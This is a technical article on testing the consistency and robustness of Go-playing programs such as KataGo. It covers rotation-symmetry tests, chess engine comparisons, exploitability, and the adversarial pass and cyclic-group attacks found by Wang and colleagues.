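D(q, r) = ½ Σ |q(a) − r(a)|,

where the sum runs over all moves a, including the pass. D is the share of the probability that would have to shift between moves to turn one policy into the other. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no move in common. Eight orientations give 28 pairs, so a tester can report the mean and the largest D for each position.

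A third measure is the share of positions where the eight policies don't all have the same top move. It is easy to understand but crude, since a switch between two equally good moves counts as much as a switch to a blunder. If the position is symmetric, equivalent moves must count as one.

The fourth measure is the loss from following the wrong version. If a_g is the top move in orientation g and S(a) is the final score that a much deeper search predicts after move a, the loss is the largest S(a) minus S(a_g), in points. This measure is the closest of the four to what matters in a game, but it relies on the deep search being right, and the search may also be wrong in positions that fool the program.

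Data from xela show how the first three work. Players name each point by a column letter, skipping I, and a row number. These are the answers of Leela Zero's network 258, with its three most likely moves.

| Orientation | Win rate | H18 | O19 | J17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.1% | 56.0% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 32.7% | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 46.7% | 31.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 51.5% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
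| 5 | 80.3% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 68.3% | 64.6% | 21.3% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 23.1% | 9.8% |

The win rate varies by 17.9 percentage points across the eight orientations, with a standard deviation of 6.0. The top move is H18 in seven orientations and O19 in the eighth. Orientations 2 and 5 differ most, with a D of at least 0.35 once xela's figures for three less likely moves are included. J17 gets 1.7% in one orientation and 23.4% in another, where a search would try it much sooner. This is not a typical position, however, since the table was a reply to another user, ez4u, who had noticed that Leela Zero's analysis of the position kept changing.

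### Worst cases, and which program to test

Estimating how often such disagreements occur takes many positions, and the mean alone can mislead. If 999 positions out of 1,000 have a range of 0.01 and the last has a range of 0.90, the mean is still only 0.011. Ordinary opponents may never reach that last position, but someone who knows about it can aim for it in every game. The tester should therefore report the worst case beside the mean, along with the sample size, because larger samples tend to turn up worse cases. If n positions drawn at random contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 6 in 100,000 for a sample of 50,000.

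The raw network, the averaged network and the searching program also need separate tests. Running the raw network once in each orientation shows how much of the symmetry it has learned. The average over all eight orientations is equivariant by construction, so even a bad network will show no disagreement, and only its accuracy is worth measuring. Search can reduce the raw network's disagreements by looking further ahead, or increase them by following different branches in different orientations.

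When the program picks its orientations at random, turning the board should change its answers no more, on average, than running it again on the same board. A tester needs to measure both differences to tell whether anything else in the program depends on orientation.

### What the evidence for Go amounts to

Averaging over eight orientations raised the move-prediction accuracy of AlphaGo's policy network by 1.1 percentage points. Averaging can change the top move only where the orientations disagree about it, so they must have disagreed in at least 1.1% of the test positions. The real share is probably much higher, because many changes will have replaced one wrong move with another, or a right move with a wrong one.

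There are a few case reports for programs that search. The user ez4u ran Leela Zero six times on the position in the table, restarting it each time and stopping after 340 to 400 playouts. The evaluations and the moves it concentrated on differed clearly from run to run. According to xela, this came from the random orientations and from parallel search threads, which reach positions in a different order each time. More search should even out these differences, but it can take many playouts. Later in the thread, xela analysed a position from a game played in 1861 where Leela Zero's policy gave one move 70–80% and another about 7%. Once the second move was on the board, the program rated it higher than the first, at 46% against 41%. It needed about half a million playouts to find that move by itself, and even more with an unlucky random seed.

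KataGo's code comes with the log of an automatic symmetry test, run on a small, old network with 10 visits and random orientations switched off. On the empty board, the program searched four moves, all equivalent, and their policy probabilities ranged from 8.6% to 9.0%. After a black stone on D4, the position is still symmetric under one reflection. The mirrored moves R4 and D17 got 13.6% and 10.9%, and R16 and Q17 got 13.6% and 11.0%, so one move in each pair got about a quarter more probability than the other. The test also included an empty 13 by 7 board in both orientations. Four equivalent moves across the two orientations got between 39% and 47%, but KataGo's networks have not been trained on boards that aren't square. A current full-size network might do much better on all these tests.

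Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, wrote in the thread that the better a network "understands" a position, the more closely its eight answers usually agree. Disagreement could then be a rough sign of the network's uncertainty. This is plausible because training on turned boards should make the answers agree most where the network has learned most. But Wu gave no measurements, and a network that made the same error in all eight orientations would show no disagreement.

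The closest recent test is *TsuGO* (2026), a benchmark that gives language models life-and-death problems, in which they have to find the move that saves or kills a group. To detect models that have memorized board layouts, its developers rotated and reflected the problems, swapped the colours and relabelled the coordinates. They checked on 300 problems that the transformed answers were still valid, but they tested each model on only ten, so one changed answer shifts a model's accuracy by ten percentage points. The results would also reveal little about KataGo, whose network was trained only on Go. In *Minor AI Bug*, a forum discussion of Leela Zero's uneven win rates on a symmetric board, one user suggested rotating and reflecting more complicated positions and recording how much the win rates change, but no one has yet done this for Go networks.

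### The evidence from chess

Chess programs have been tested for consistency far more than Go programs, although pawns and castling make chess less suited to these tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that even a left–right reflection doesn't produce an equivalent position if a player can still castle, because the reflected king stands on a file from which the rules don't allow castling. In that paper's test of language models, 349 of 500 reflected positions lost castling rights, so they were only approximately equivalent to the originals.

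Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 chess positions without pawns or castling rights, so that rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. Both sides had the same four pieces. They evaluated each position and its seven rotations and reflections with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, and recorded the largest difference. They ran three other checks on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. In one, they swapped the colours and flipped the board, which is always valid in chess. In the other two, they compared the evaluation before and after the only legal move, or before and after the program's own recommended move, since neither should change who is winning.

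The evaluations run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 means a difference of 25 percentage points in win probability if the chance of a draw stays the same. The program searched 400 nodes (roughly what Go programmers call visits) per evaluation.

| Check | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
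| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but the program still badly misjudged about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) in at least one orientation. In one position from a master game, the program recommended a blunder, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move was played. Swapping the colours causes little trouble, presumably because the network, like KataGo's, receives the board from the point of view of the player to move.

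Fluri and colleagues tested the effect of search mainly on recommended moves. For rotations and reflections they report only two levels.

| Nodes | Recommended move: over 0.05 | Over 0.5 | Rotations and reflections: over 0.05 | Over 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.9% | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.07% | not tested | not tested |
| 200 | 26.8% | 0.04% | not tested | not tested |
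| 400 | 19.5% | 0.03% | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | under 0.01% | 15.0% | 0.05% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | under 0.01% | not tested | not tested |

The first hundred nodes of search removed most of the large failures. Further search helped less, and four times as much reduced the large differences between orientations by less than half.

Random sampling also missed some of the worst cases. At 1,600 nodes, Fluri and colleagues replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that had produced the largest differences under a half turn. This is a milder form of what a trained adversary does to a Go program. Among 50,000 positions, the same number as in random sampling, between 0.2% and 0.5% had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% for random sampling. One of the three runs found a difference above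 1.0, which random sampling had not.

Their results for Stockfish, the most widely used chess program, suggest that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. They matched two versions to Leela's strength at 400 nodes. The version with a neural network needed 81,000 nodes, and its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 between orientations in 1.8% of positions. The version with a handwritten evaluation needed 4.1 million nodes, and its evaluations differed by that much in 0.4% of positions. When it was limited to 81,000 nodes, that rate rose to 6.9%. These rates can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win much sooner.

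Later work on the chess engine Stockfish suggests caution, because test results can depend on the positions chosen and the search depth. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found deviations under every relation they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced those results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), but noted that the original test had searched only ten half-moves ahead and that many of its positions were random or came from chess puzzles. When they searched 21,000 positions from real games to 20 half-moves, an average of 3.4% of reflected pairs violated the relation, and almost none did once the tolerance exceeded 0.3 of a pawn. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations always stopped once the search was deep enough.

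Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which changes the branches the search explores first. When they forced the same order on the original and reflected boards, most of the differences fell to exactly zero. They conclude that the discrepancies are a feature of the search and not a bug. That is a fair description of the code, but at least one of the two evaluations was still inaccurate at that depth. Testing only the program with search is therefore not enough, because a discrepancy caused by the search can look just like a flaw in the evaluation function.

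Go networks are probably more consistent on ordinary positions than Leela Chess Zero was on its synthetic ones, because they usually train on all eight orientations of the board. Chess networks are not trained to treat rotated boards as equivalent, and they rarely train on boards without pawns. The Go networks' advantage may largely disappear on positions that hardly ever occur in self-play.

### A test to run on KataGo

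The test needs three sets of positions, and the sizes given are only suggestions. The first set has 1,000 ordinary positions, each from a different game. The second has 200 ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker puts a fleeing group in atari on every move, driving it diagonally across the board until it hits the edge or reaches a friendly stone that saves it. Ladders are useful because reading out the moves gives the right answer, and because the outcome can depend on a distant stone.

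The third set consists of positions from 10, 20 and 40 moves before the capture of a cyclic group. They come from games between KataGo and a trained adversary, which the website *Adversarial policies in Go* offers for download. Each is paired with an ordinary position that has a similar move number and predicted score. Without this matching, a difference between the sets might only reflect how full or how lopsided the boards are.

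1. Load each position as a sequence of moves, under Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation recommends this because it handles ko correctly and because the network may use the move history. A command that places the stones directly, `set_position`, leaves the history out, so a second run with it shows how much the history matters.

2. Run the command `kata-raw-nn all`. According to KataGo's *GTP Extensions*, it prints the network's evaluation in all eight orientations, including win probability, score, policy and ownership. Check on a position with one obvious move that the eight policies all refer to the original board. Then compute the range, the standard deviation, D and the top moves.

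3. Rotate or reflect the whole game record and repeat step 2. The same eight win probabilities should come back, possibly in a different order and with tiny rounding differences. Anything else means that the record was turned incorrectly.

4. Swap the colours, the player to move and the side that receives komi. KataGo reports White's chances, so White's win probability before the swap should equal Black's after it. KataGo's input is the same in both cases, so a real difference points to a mistake in the test, not in the network.

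5. Test the searching program with, say, 1, 100 and 1,600 visits. Use one search thread, a fixed random seed and a fixed orientation, and switch off the pruning of equivalent moves. Run `clear_cache` before every search. KataGo stores its network evaluations, and a stored answer would hide the effect of a new orientation or seed.

6. Switch the random orientations back on and repeat step 5 with ten seeds for each version of the board. Compare the variation between versions with the variation between seeds.

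7. For every position where the top move changes, estimate the loss in points with a much deeper search. For ladders and cyclic groups, play the position out as well.

For each set, report the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum of every measure. The patterns below would be the most informative.

| Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The orientations disagree far more on cyclic positions than on matched ordinary ones, and their mean is close to the truth | The error depends mostly on orientation, so averaging should help a lot |
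| The orientations disagree on cyclic positions, and their mean is also far from the truth | Averaging removes part of the error and leaves the rest |
| The orientations agree on cyclic positions but are all wrong | The network has the same flaw in every orientation, and averaging can't repair it |
| The raw network disagrees, but the searching program doesn't | Search makes up for the asymmetry at that number of visits |
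| The searching program varies as much between seeds as between versions of the board | The remaining differences are random variation in the search |

Distinguishing the first three results requires positions with known answers. A computer can supply those answers for late endgames. Husna and Müller (2024) analysed KataGo using a solver that splits the board into independent regions and finds the exact outcome of puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long. A large cyclic group in the middle of the board doesn't split up as neatly, so the practical check is to have a player who knows the attack continue from the position and see whether the group survives.

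## How does an automated adversary find a weakness?

Playing against a network can expose even an error that it makes in all eight board orientations, because the score of a finished game doesn't depend on the network's evaluation. Wang and colleagues automated this by training other networks solely to beat KataGo. The first learned to make KataGo pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second learned to capture cyclic groups.

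### Exploitability

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, judge a program by its result against the worst opponent it could possibly meet. For Go, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let u(σ, π) be the average result of a player σ against a fixed program π when each takes Black half the time. Two perfect players would average 0. The exploitability of π is

E(π) = max u(σ, π),

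where the maximum runs over every possible way of playing σ. A player who reaches the maximum is a best response to π. If π plays perfectly, E(π) is 0. If some opponent can beat π in every game, E(π) is 1.

Nobody can compute this maximum for Go. Researchers have done it for a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has around 10¹⁷⁰. They can, however, train one particular adversary and count its wins. If it wins a share w of its games, its average result is w − (1 − w), and a best response does at least as well, so

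E(π) ≥ 2w − 1.

If an adversary wins 97.3% of its games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.946, apart from sampling error. A win rate of 3% is inconclusive, because the program may be robust or the adversary may have been trained badly.

The exact value would also be less informative than it sounds. Suppose a program always plays the same move in the same position. Komi includes a half point, so there are no draws, and one colour wins with perfect play. A best response wins every game with that colour. With the other colour, it wins every game if it can steer the program into one losing mistake, and otherwise loses every game. The program's exploitability is therefore either 0 or 1, and no one thinks today's programs play perfectly on a 19×19 board. KataGo's moves are partly random, which allows values in between, but it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find a winning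 strategy.

Timbers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small poker game. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a player that roughly approximates perfect play has 1.01 (the unit in poker is chips, so values can exceed 1). By this measure the two are about equally weak, but the second was much harder for their learning adversary to exploit.

### What the attacker may do

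In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the adversary is an ordinary player that can place stones or pass and must win under the rules. The victim is fixed and does not learn from its losses. The adversary may run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but it may not read the weights. Security researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

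These rules still allow some uninteresting ways to win. An attacker could train KataGo for another year, or let it search far deeper than the victim, but this would just produce a stronger Go program. Wang and colleagues therefore also track how much computation the adversary uses, and they look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Such a loop suggests that the adversary has found a specific flaw.

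### Training against a frozen victim

In self-play, a network plays against itself. In victim-play, the adversary plays every game against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because it is meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

The adversary's network is much smaller than the main KataGo network it plays against. It has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, compared with 40 blocks with 256 channels each in the victim, and one evaluation takes about 1/48 of the computation. It starts from random weights because the threat model rules out copying the victim's weights. A random start also makes the adversary more likely to find unusual strategies instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.

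A random network loses every game against a strong opponent, so it would learn nothing from wins and losses alone. KataGo's extra training targets help because even a lost game shows which points each side ended up owning. The adversary also trained on a curriculum of KataGo's earlier networks, which are public. It started against a weak one and moved to a stronger one when it won more than half its games.

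The curriculum that produced the cyclic attack had 28 stages. In the first 11, the adversary played successively stronger KataGo networks that did not use search, starting with one as small as its own. After that, the opponent's network stayed the same while its search increased from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance to each new stage.

### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

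The adversary also uses tree search, normally with 600 visits per move, but a standard search would reject traps that usually work against the victim. On the opponent's turns, a standard search looks for the opponent's best reply. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that fails against one correct reply, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of only 3%. A standard search finds the reply, follows it more and more often, and rates the trap as a losing move, even though it works against this victim 97 times in 100.

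Adversarial tree search, which Wang and colleagues abbreviate to A-MCTS, picks the adversary's moves with KataGo's usual formula and the adversary's own network, and picks the victim's moves with the victim's network. The averages that guide the search include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, presumably because the adversary's value head was trained only on those.

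The versions differ in how faithfully they imitate the victim.

| Version | How it predicts the victim's reply | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-MCTS-S | Samples a move from the victim's policy head | One victim evaluation per reply |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy head over orientations first, as KataGo can do at the root | Up to eight evaluations per reply |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs the victim's own tree search | As many evaluations as the victim has visits |

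A-MCTS-S predicts a victim without search almost perfectly, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. A-MCTS-R removes that error, but the computation it needs soon becomes impractical. Imitating a victim with 4,096 visits could take about 2.5 million victim evaluations for a single move. The main adversaries trained with A-MCTS-S.

A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S against KataGo with 4,096 visits. This is weak evidence that KataGo makes much the same mistake in every board orientation.

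Imitating the victim's search helped an earlier, less trained adversary, but it made no difference for the final one at up to 128 victim visits, because the simpler version already won nearly every game. The benefit returns in harder games. A Go expert on the team found five positions in which the adversary had lost a winning position against a victim using a million visits. Simulating 10 victim visits was enough to find the right move in two of them, and 100 was enough in a third. The other two needed 10,000 and 100,000.

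### The pass attack

The first successful adversary took a corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could have captured most of them easily, but it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary's corner counted in full, while its weak stones kept most of KataGo's much larger area from counting.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the victim.

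In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before the end, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's score predictions for these positions were typically off by less than 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 220. So even a network a fraction of KataGo's size can learn to judge such boards. KataGo probably misjudged them because no similar positions had come up in its self-play.

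Simple attacks are sometimes enough to get KataGo to pass. Wang and colleagues wrote a player that makes random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of its games when KataGo took Black and didn't search. Another player, which chose uniformly at random among the legal moves, won every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. These simple players won mostly because White gets komi, whereas the trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

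A little search stops these attacks. The random players failed once KataGo had 4 visits. When KataGo had 8 visits, the trained adversary won 15.3% of games, or 87.8% if it simulated KataGo's search. With 16 visits, the simulating version won only 8%, and with 32 the attack no longer worked. This is probably because a search that tries two passes in a row reaches the end of the game, where it uses the real score instead of the value head's estimate.

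### Is it only a trick of the scoring?

Some readers objected that KataGo had really won the games it lost to the pass attack. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* argued that KataGo would have won under the rules that humans use, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, that players usually remove dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor scoring, and that the adversary still loses on any realistic judgement.

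They are right about what a human referee would decide, but it doesn't follow that KataGo was playing by human rules and lost unfairly. KataGo's network receives the rules in force as part of its input, and it had trained on these rules more than on any other set, yet it misjudged the score by more than 200 points. Wu, who wrote KataGo, put these rules' share of the training data at only a few percent, or 10 to 20% counting close variants. KataGo also has options that make it pass when a human would, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off.

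Still, the objection limits what the pass attack shows, because most users would never notice a defect that makes a program lose only when nobody removes the dead stones. The researchers themselves treated the attack as an obstacle. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, they blocked it so that later adversaries would not get stuck learning the same trick.

A few lines of code block the pass attack. They let KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside the territory of its own pass-alive groups, and they stop it from playing inside that territory. With this change, the pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. The change weakens KataGo only slightly. Against the original, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

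The defense also created a new weakness. It is often best to leave a seki alone, but a program that is not allowed to pass sometimes has nowhere else to play. In one game, the undefended KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. From the same position, the defended version had to break the seki, lost its stones in the corner and would have lost the game by 25.5 points. The researchers found this weakness because another adversary, which had started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, repeatedly set up such positions.

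### The cyclic attack

Against the defended victim, the same training method produced an adversary that plays quite differently. It gives up most of the board, gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, then surrounds and captures that group. These are its results with 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's search | Passing defence | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | On | 1,048 of 1,048 |
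| None | Off | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | On | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 visits | Off | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The results without the defence rule out the seki problem, or any other quirk of the altered victim, as the explanation. The objection about scoring doesn't apply either, because the adversary takes the deciding stones by ordinary capture and any human referee would give it the win. KataGo is far stronger than any professional at 4,096 visits, and the attack still wins most games when KataGo uses a million or more.

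The attack took much more computation than the first one, about 2,223 days on one V100, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But the adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. Most of the computation went to the victim's long searches in the last stages of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation, already won 64.6% of its games at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

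The adversary did not find cyclic groups straight away. A Go expert on the team sampled games from the whole training run and saw no consistent plan in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by kos and by single stones in atari. KataGo would fill one of its own last two liberties to keep the group connected and lose everything on the next move. This worked when KataGo played without search, but almost never at 4,096 visits, where its search could find the capture in advance.

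From about 270 million steps, most of the attacks used cyclic groups, but they still failed against search until nearly 500 million. The later attacks left more moves between KataGo's last chance to save the group and the capture. The expert counted these moves and found that an attack needed a gap of at least three to beat KataGo when it used search. The longer the gap, the deeper KataGo has to search to see the danger in time.

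The earliest network in the curriculum, playing without search, was one of the weakest victims, but it began to win more often once the improving adversary started targeting large groups. When it was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The expert doubts that it understood the threat any better than before.

The adversary can play on smaller boards, but it builds cyclic groups only at 12×12 and above. Those are also the only sizes on which it beat KataGo with 8,192 visits.

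### One game from lure to capture

Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. The victim is the defended KataGo with 1,600 visits, playing Black.

The adversary's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in the same position would agree. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small white group in one quarter of the board. The group's eye space is a 2×2 square, which can make only one eye, so Go players count the group as dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines, close to the edge, and lets KataGo control the centre. The researchers suspect that this makes KataGo confident enough to ignore later moves in the centre.

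At move 74, White starts using its dead stones again. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's group extends around them until it connects to itself and forms a ring, while other white stones close in on the ring from outside.

Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert thinks that a person who had played for only a few months might find such a move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 makes escape impossible, and KataGo never has a chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

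The published analysis of this game gives no later win estimates for KataGo, but other games show the general pattern. For most of a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost. On average, KataGo's estimates become about as accurate as in self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one game with a long ko fight, its estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, while the adversary's estimate changed slowly and was never as confident.

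The attack can fail even after the adversary has set up the ring. In ten games that the adversary lost, it had always set up a ring that was complete or one stone short. In four of these games, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo escaped. Some of these failures occurred because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without lookahead, and so predicted that it would keep ignoring the danger. In the other six, KataGo escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the threat, but its moves also looked like ordinary ways to finish a game it evaluated as winning.

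### A champion that loses to beginners

On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. The earlier estimate put KataGo at around 4,500 with 512 playouts, so the adversary's rating would work out to more than 5,100, far above any human's.

Both adversaries play like beginners. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played each adversary twice, once with each colour. According to the project page *Human games*, Wang beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu numbers fall as players improve, from around 30 for someone who has just learned the rules to 1, after which the dan ranks begin.

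The researchers point out a flaw in these tests. The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search, so its moves were based on the wrong replies. An accurate model of each opponent might have helped, but probably not much, because the adversary does worse even against KataGo networks other than the one it trained on, and a human novice differs from that network much more than they do.

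So the results form the loop that the threat model requires. Self-play is known to struggle in games with such loops, like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy beats all the others. But some researchers had argued that in real games like Go, these loops become rarer as the players get stronger, which made one seem unlikely at this level of play.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The cyclic adversary was trained against KataGo but also won a few games against other programs, which suggests that the flaw is not unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it, without further training, on Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates are uncertain, roughly 3 to 12% against Leela Zero and 1 to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

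Those rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would normally expect to win no games against either program. The adversary also had the wrong model of its opponent, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. The test therefore doesn't show whether Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are harder to fool or only harder for this adversary to predict. The second seems more likely, since people who learned the attack from the adversary's games later beat other programs with it.

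### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a very similar method at about the same time. Their adversary also trains against a frozen opponent and uses the opponent's policy head to choose the opponent's moves in the search tree. They intended the method as a general way to estimate exploitability, including in games with hidden cards, and checked it on small games where the exact exploitability is known. Against moderately good players in those games, the adversary achieved about 95% or more of what a perfect best response would.

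In Go, the adversary attacked two versions of AlphaZero that searched 800 simulations per move. The first had learned its values from the final results of games, as AlphaZero normally does, and the second from its own estimates 25 steps later in each game. The second was stronger and won about 77% of the games between them, but the adversary beat it in about 40% of games and beat the first in about 20%.

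Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't establish that the stronger program was more exploitable. The next experiment showed how loose such bounds can be. When the researchers trained the adversary on a curriculum that began at 1 simulation and rose in steps to 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the training curve as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search but only 65% at 800 simulations. On either reading, much of the apparent robustness was due to the earlier adversary's insufficient training.

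The result is harder to interpret than the one for KataGo because this AlphaZero is private and has never played a rated human. Wang and colleagues used chains of comparisons with other programs to estimate its rating with 800 simulations. The estimates ranged from about 3,170 to 3,810, all below the top human's 3,845. Another comparison, through older versions of AlphaGo, put it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, so it may or may not have been superhuman.

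### Adding harmless stones

Lan and colleagues searched for weaknesses without training an opponent. They took positions from real games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and looked for cases where the program then blundered. These altered positions resemble adversarial examples in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice makes a network mistake one object for another.

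The hard part is deciding which added stones are harmless. The researchers evaluated positions using KataGo with 800 simulations, and accepted an added stone only if it lay in territory that already belonged to one side and changed KataGo's estimated win probability by no more than 0.1. The player to move also had to stay the same. An attack on the policy succeeded if the program's chosen move had been sound in the original position but lowered the win probability by at least 0.5 in the altered one. Since KataGo could make the same mistake, they made its search include the move that had been best before the stones were added.

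Each game yields around 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to check. If the program's estimate for an altered position is wrong by at least 0.5, and the true value has moved by at most 0.1, the estimate must differ from the examiner's value for the original position by at least 0.4. Checking for this difference takes only one network evaluation per position and eliminates more than 99% of the candidates.

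On 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, the method found at least one position that fooled KataGo in the following shares of games.

| KataGo's simulations | Win estimate wrong by 0.5 or more | Losing move chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

Three amateur players checked 100 examples chosen at random from all the experiments. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in every example, quickly in 90% of them and after discussion in the rest. They could always see that the move was a mistake when the raw network had chosen it, but in only 70% of cases when it was chosen with search.

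Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and in the altered positions those moves include a pointless one by KataGo that it would not have played. An attacker who can place stones for the opponent could also just make the opponent resign.

An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports the point about history. They noticed that many attacks worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move. So they evaluated each position twice, the second time with the recent moves in a different order, and averaged the two policies. Symmetry averaging uses the same idea but changes the board's orientation instead of the move order. Without search, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for attacks with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for attacks with up to two.

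Like the rotation test, the method is still useful for checking what the network has learned. It doesn't show that anyone could win a game this way. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they found no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they discovered, and they called this an open problem at a time when only the pass attack was known. The cyclic adversary uses only legal moves to steer KataGo into positions it misjudges.

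## Do averaging over orientations and deeper search protect a program?

Averaging over orientations probably does little against the cyclic attack. Deeper search does more, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move. Neither method requires retraining the network. Both combine many network evaluations into one judgement, which reduces errors that differ between evaluations but does little when nearly all of them are wrong in the same way.

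### What averaging removes

The earlier split of the squared error applies to one position. To see how much averaging helps over many positions of the same kind, we can treat the network's error as random. In each orientation it has a mean b (the bias) and a variance σ², and the errors in any two orientations have correlation ρ. All eight orientations deviate from the bias together if ρ is 1, whereas a large error in one orientation doesn't make a large error in another any more likely if ρ is 0.

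The variance of the sum of eight such errors consists of eight variances, each σ², and 56 covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by 8² gives the variance of the average:

(8σ² + 56ρσ²) / 64 = σ²(1 + 7ρ) / 8.

This variance also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/8. Averaging leaves the shared part, ρσ², unchanged and cuts the part that varies with orientation to an eighth. The expected squared error is the variance plus b², and averaging doesn't change b.

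| Correlation ρ | Variance left after averaging | Standard deviation left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 99% | almost 100% |

Suppose the network rates a lost position between 0.96 and 0.98 in all eight orientations. The average is about 0.97, so averaging leaves the rating about as high as before.

Averaging could still help the policy head if the network read the position correctly in just one orientation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the policy head gives the move that saves a cyclic group a probability of 40% in one orientation and 1% in the other seven. The average is 5.9%. After 100 playouts, that adds about 0.65 to the move's score in KataGo's search formula, compared with 0.11 for a probability of 1%, so the search would try the move much sooner. With a single random orientation, the move would get only 1% seven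 times out of eight. Averaging doesn't help if the move gets 1% in all eight orientations.

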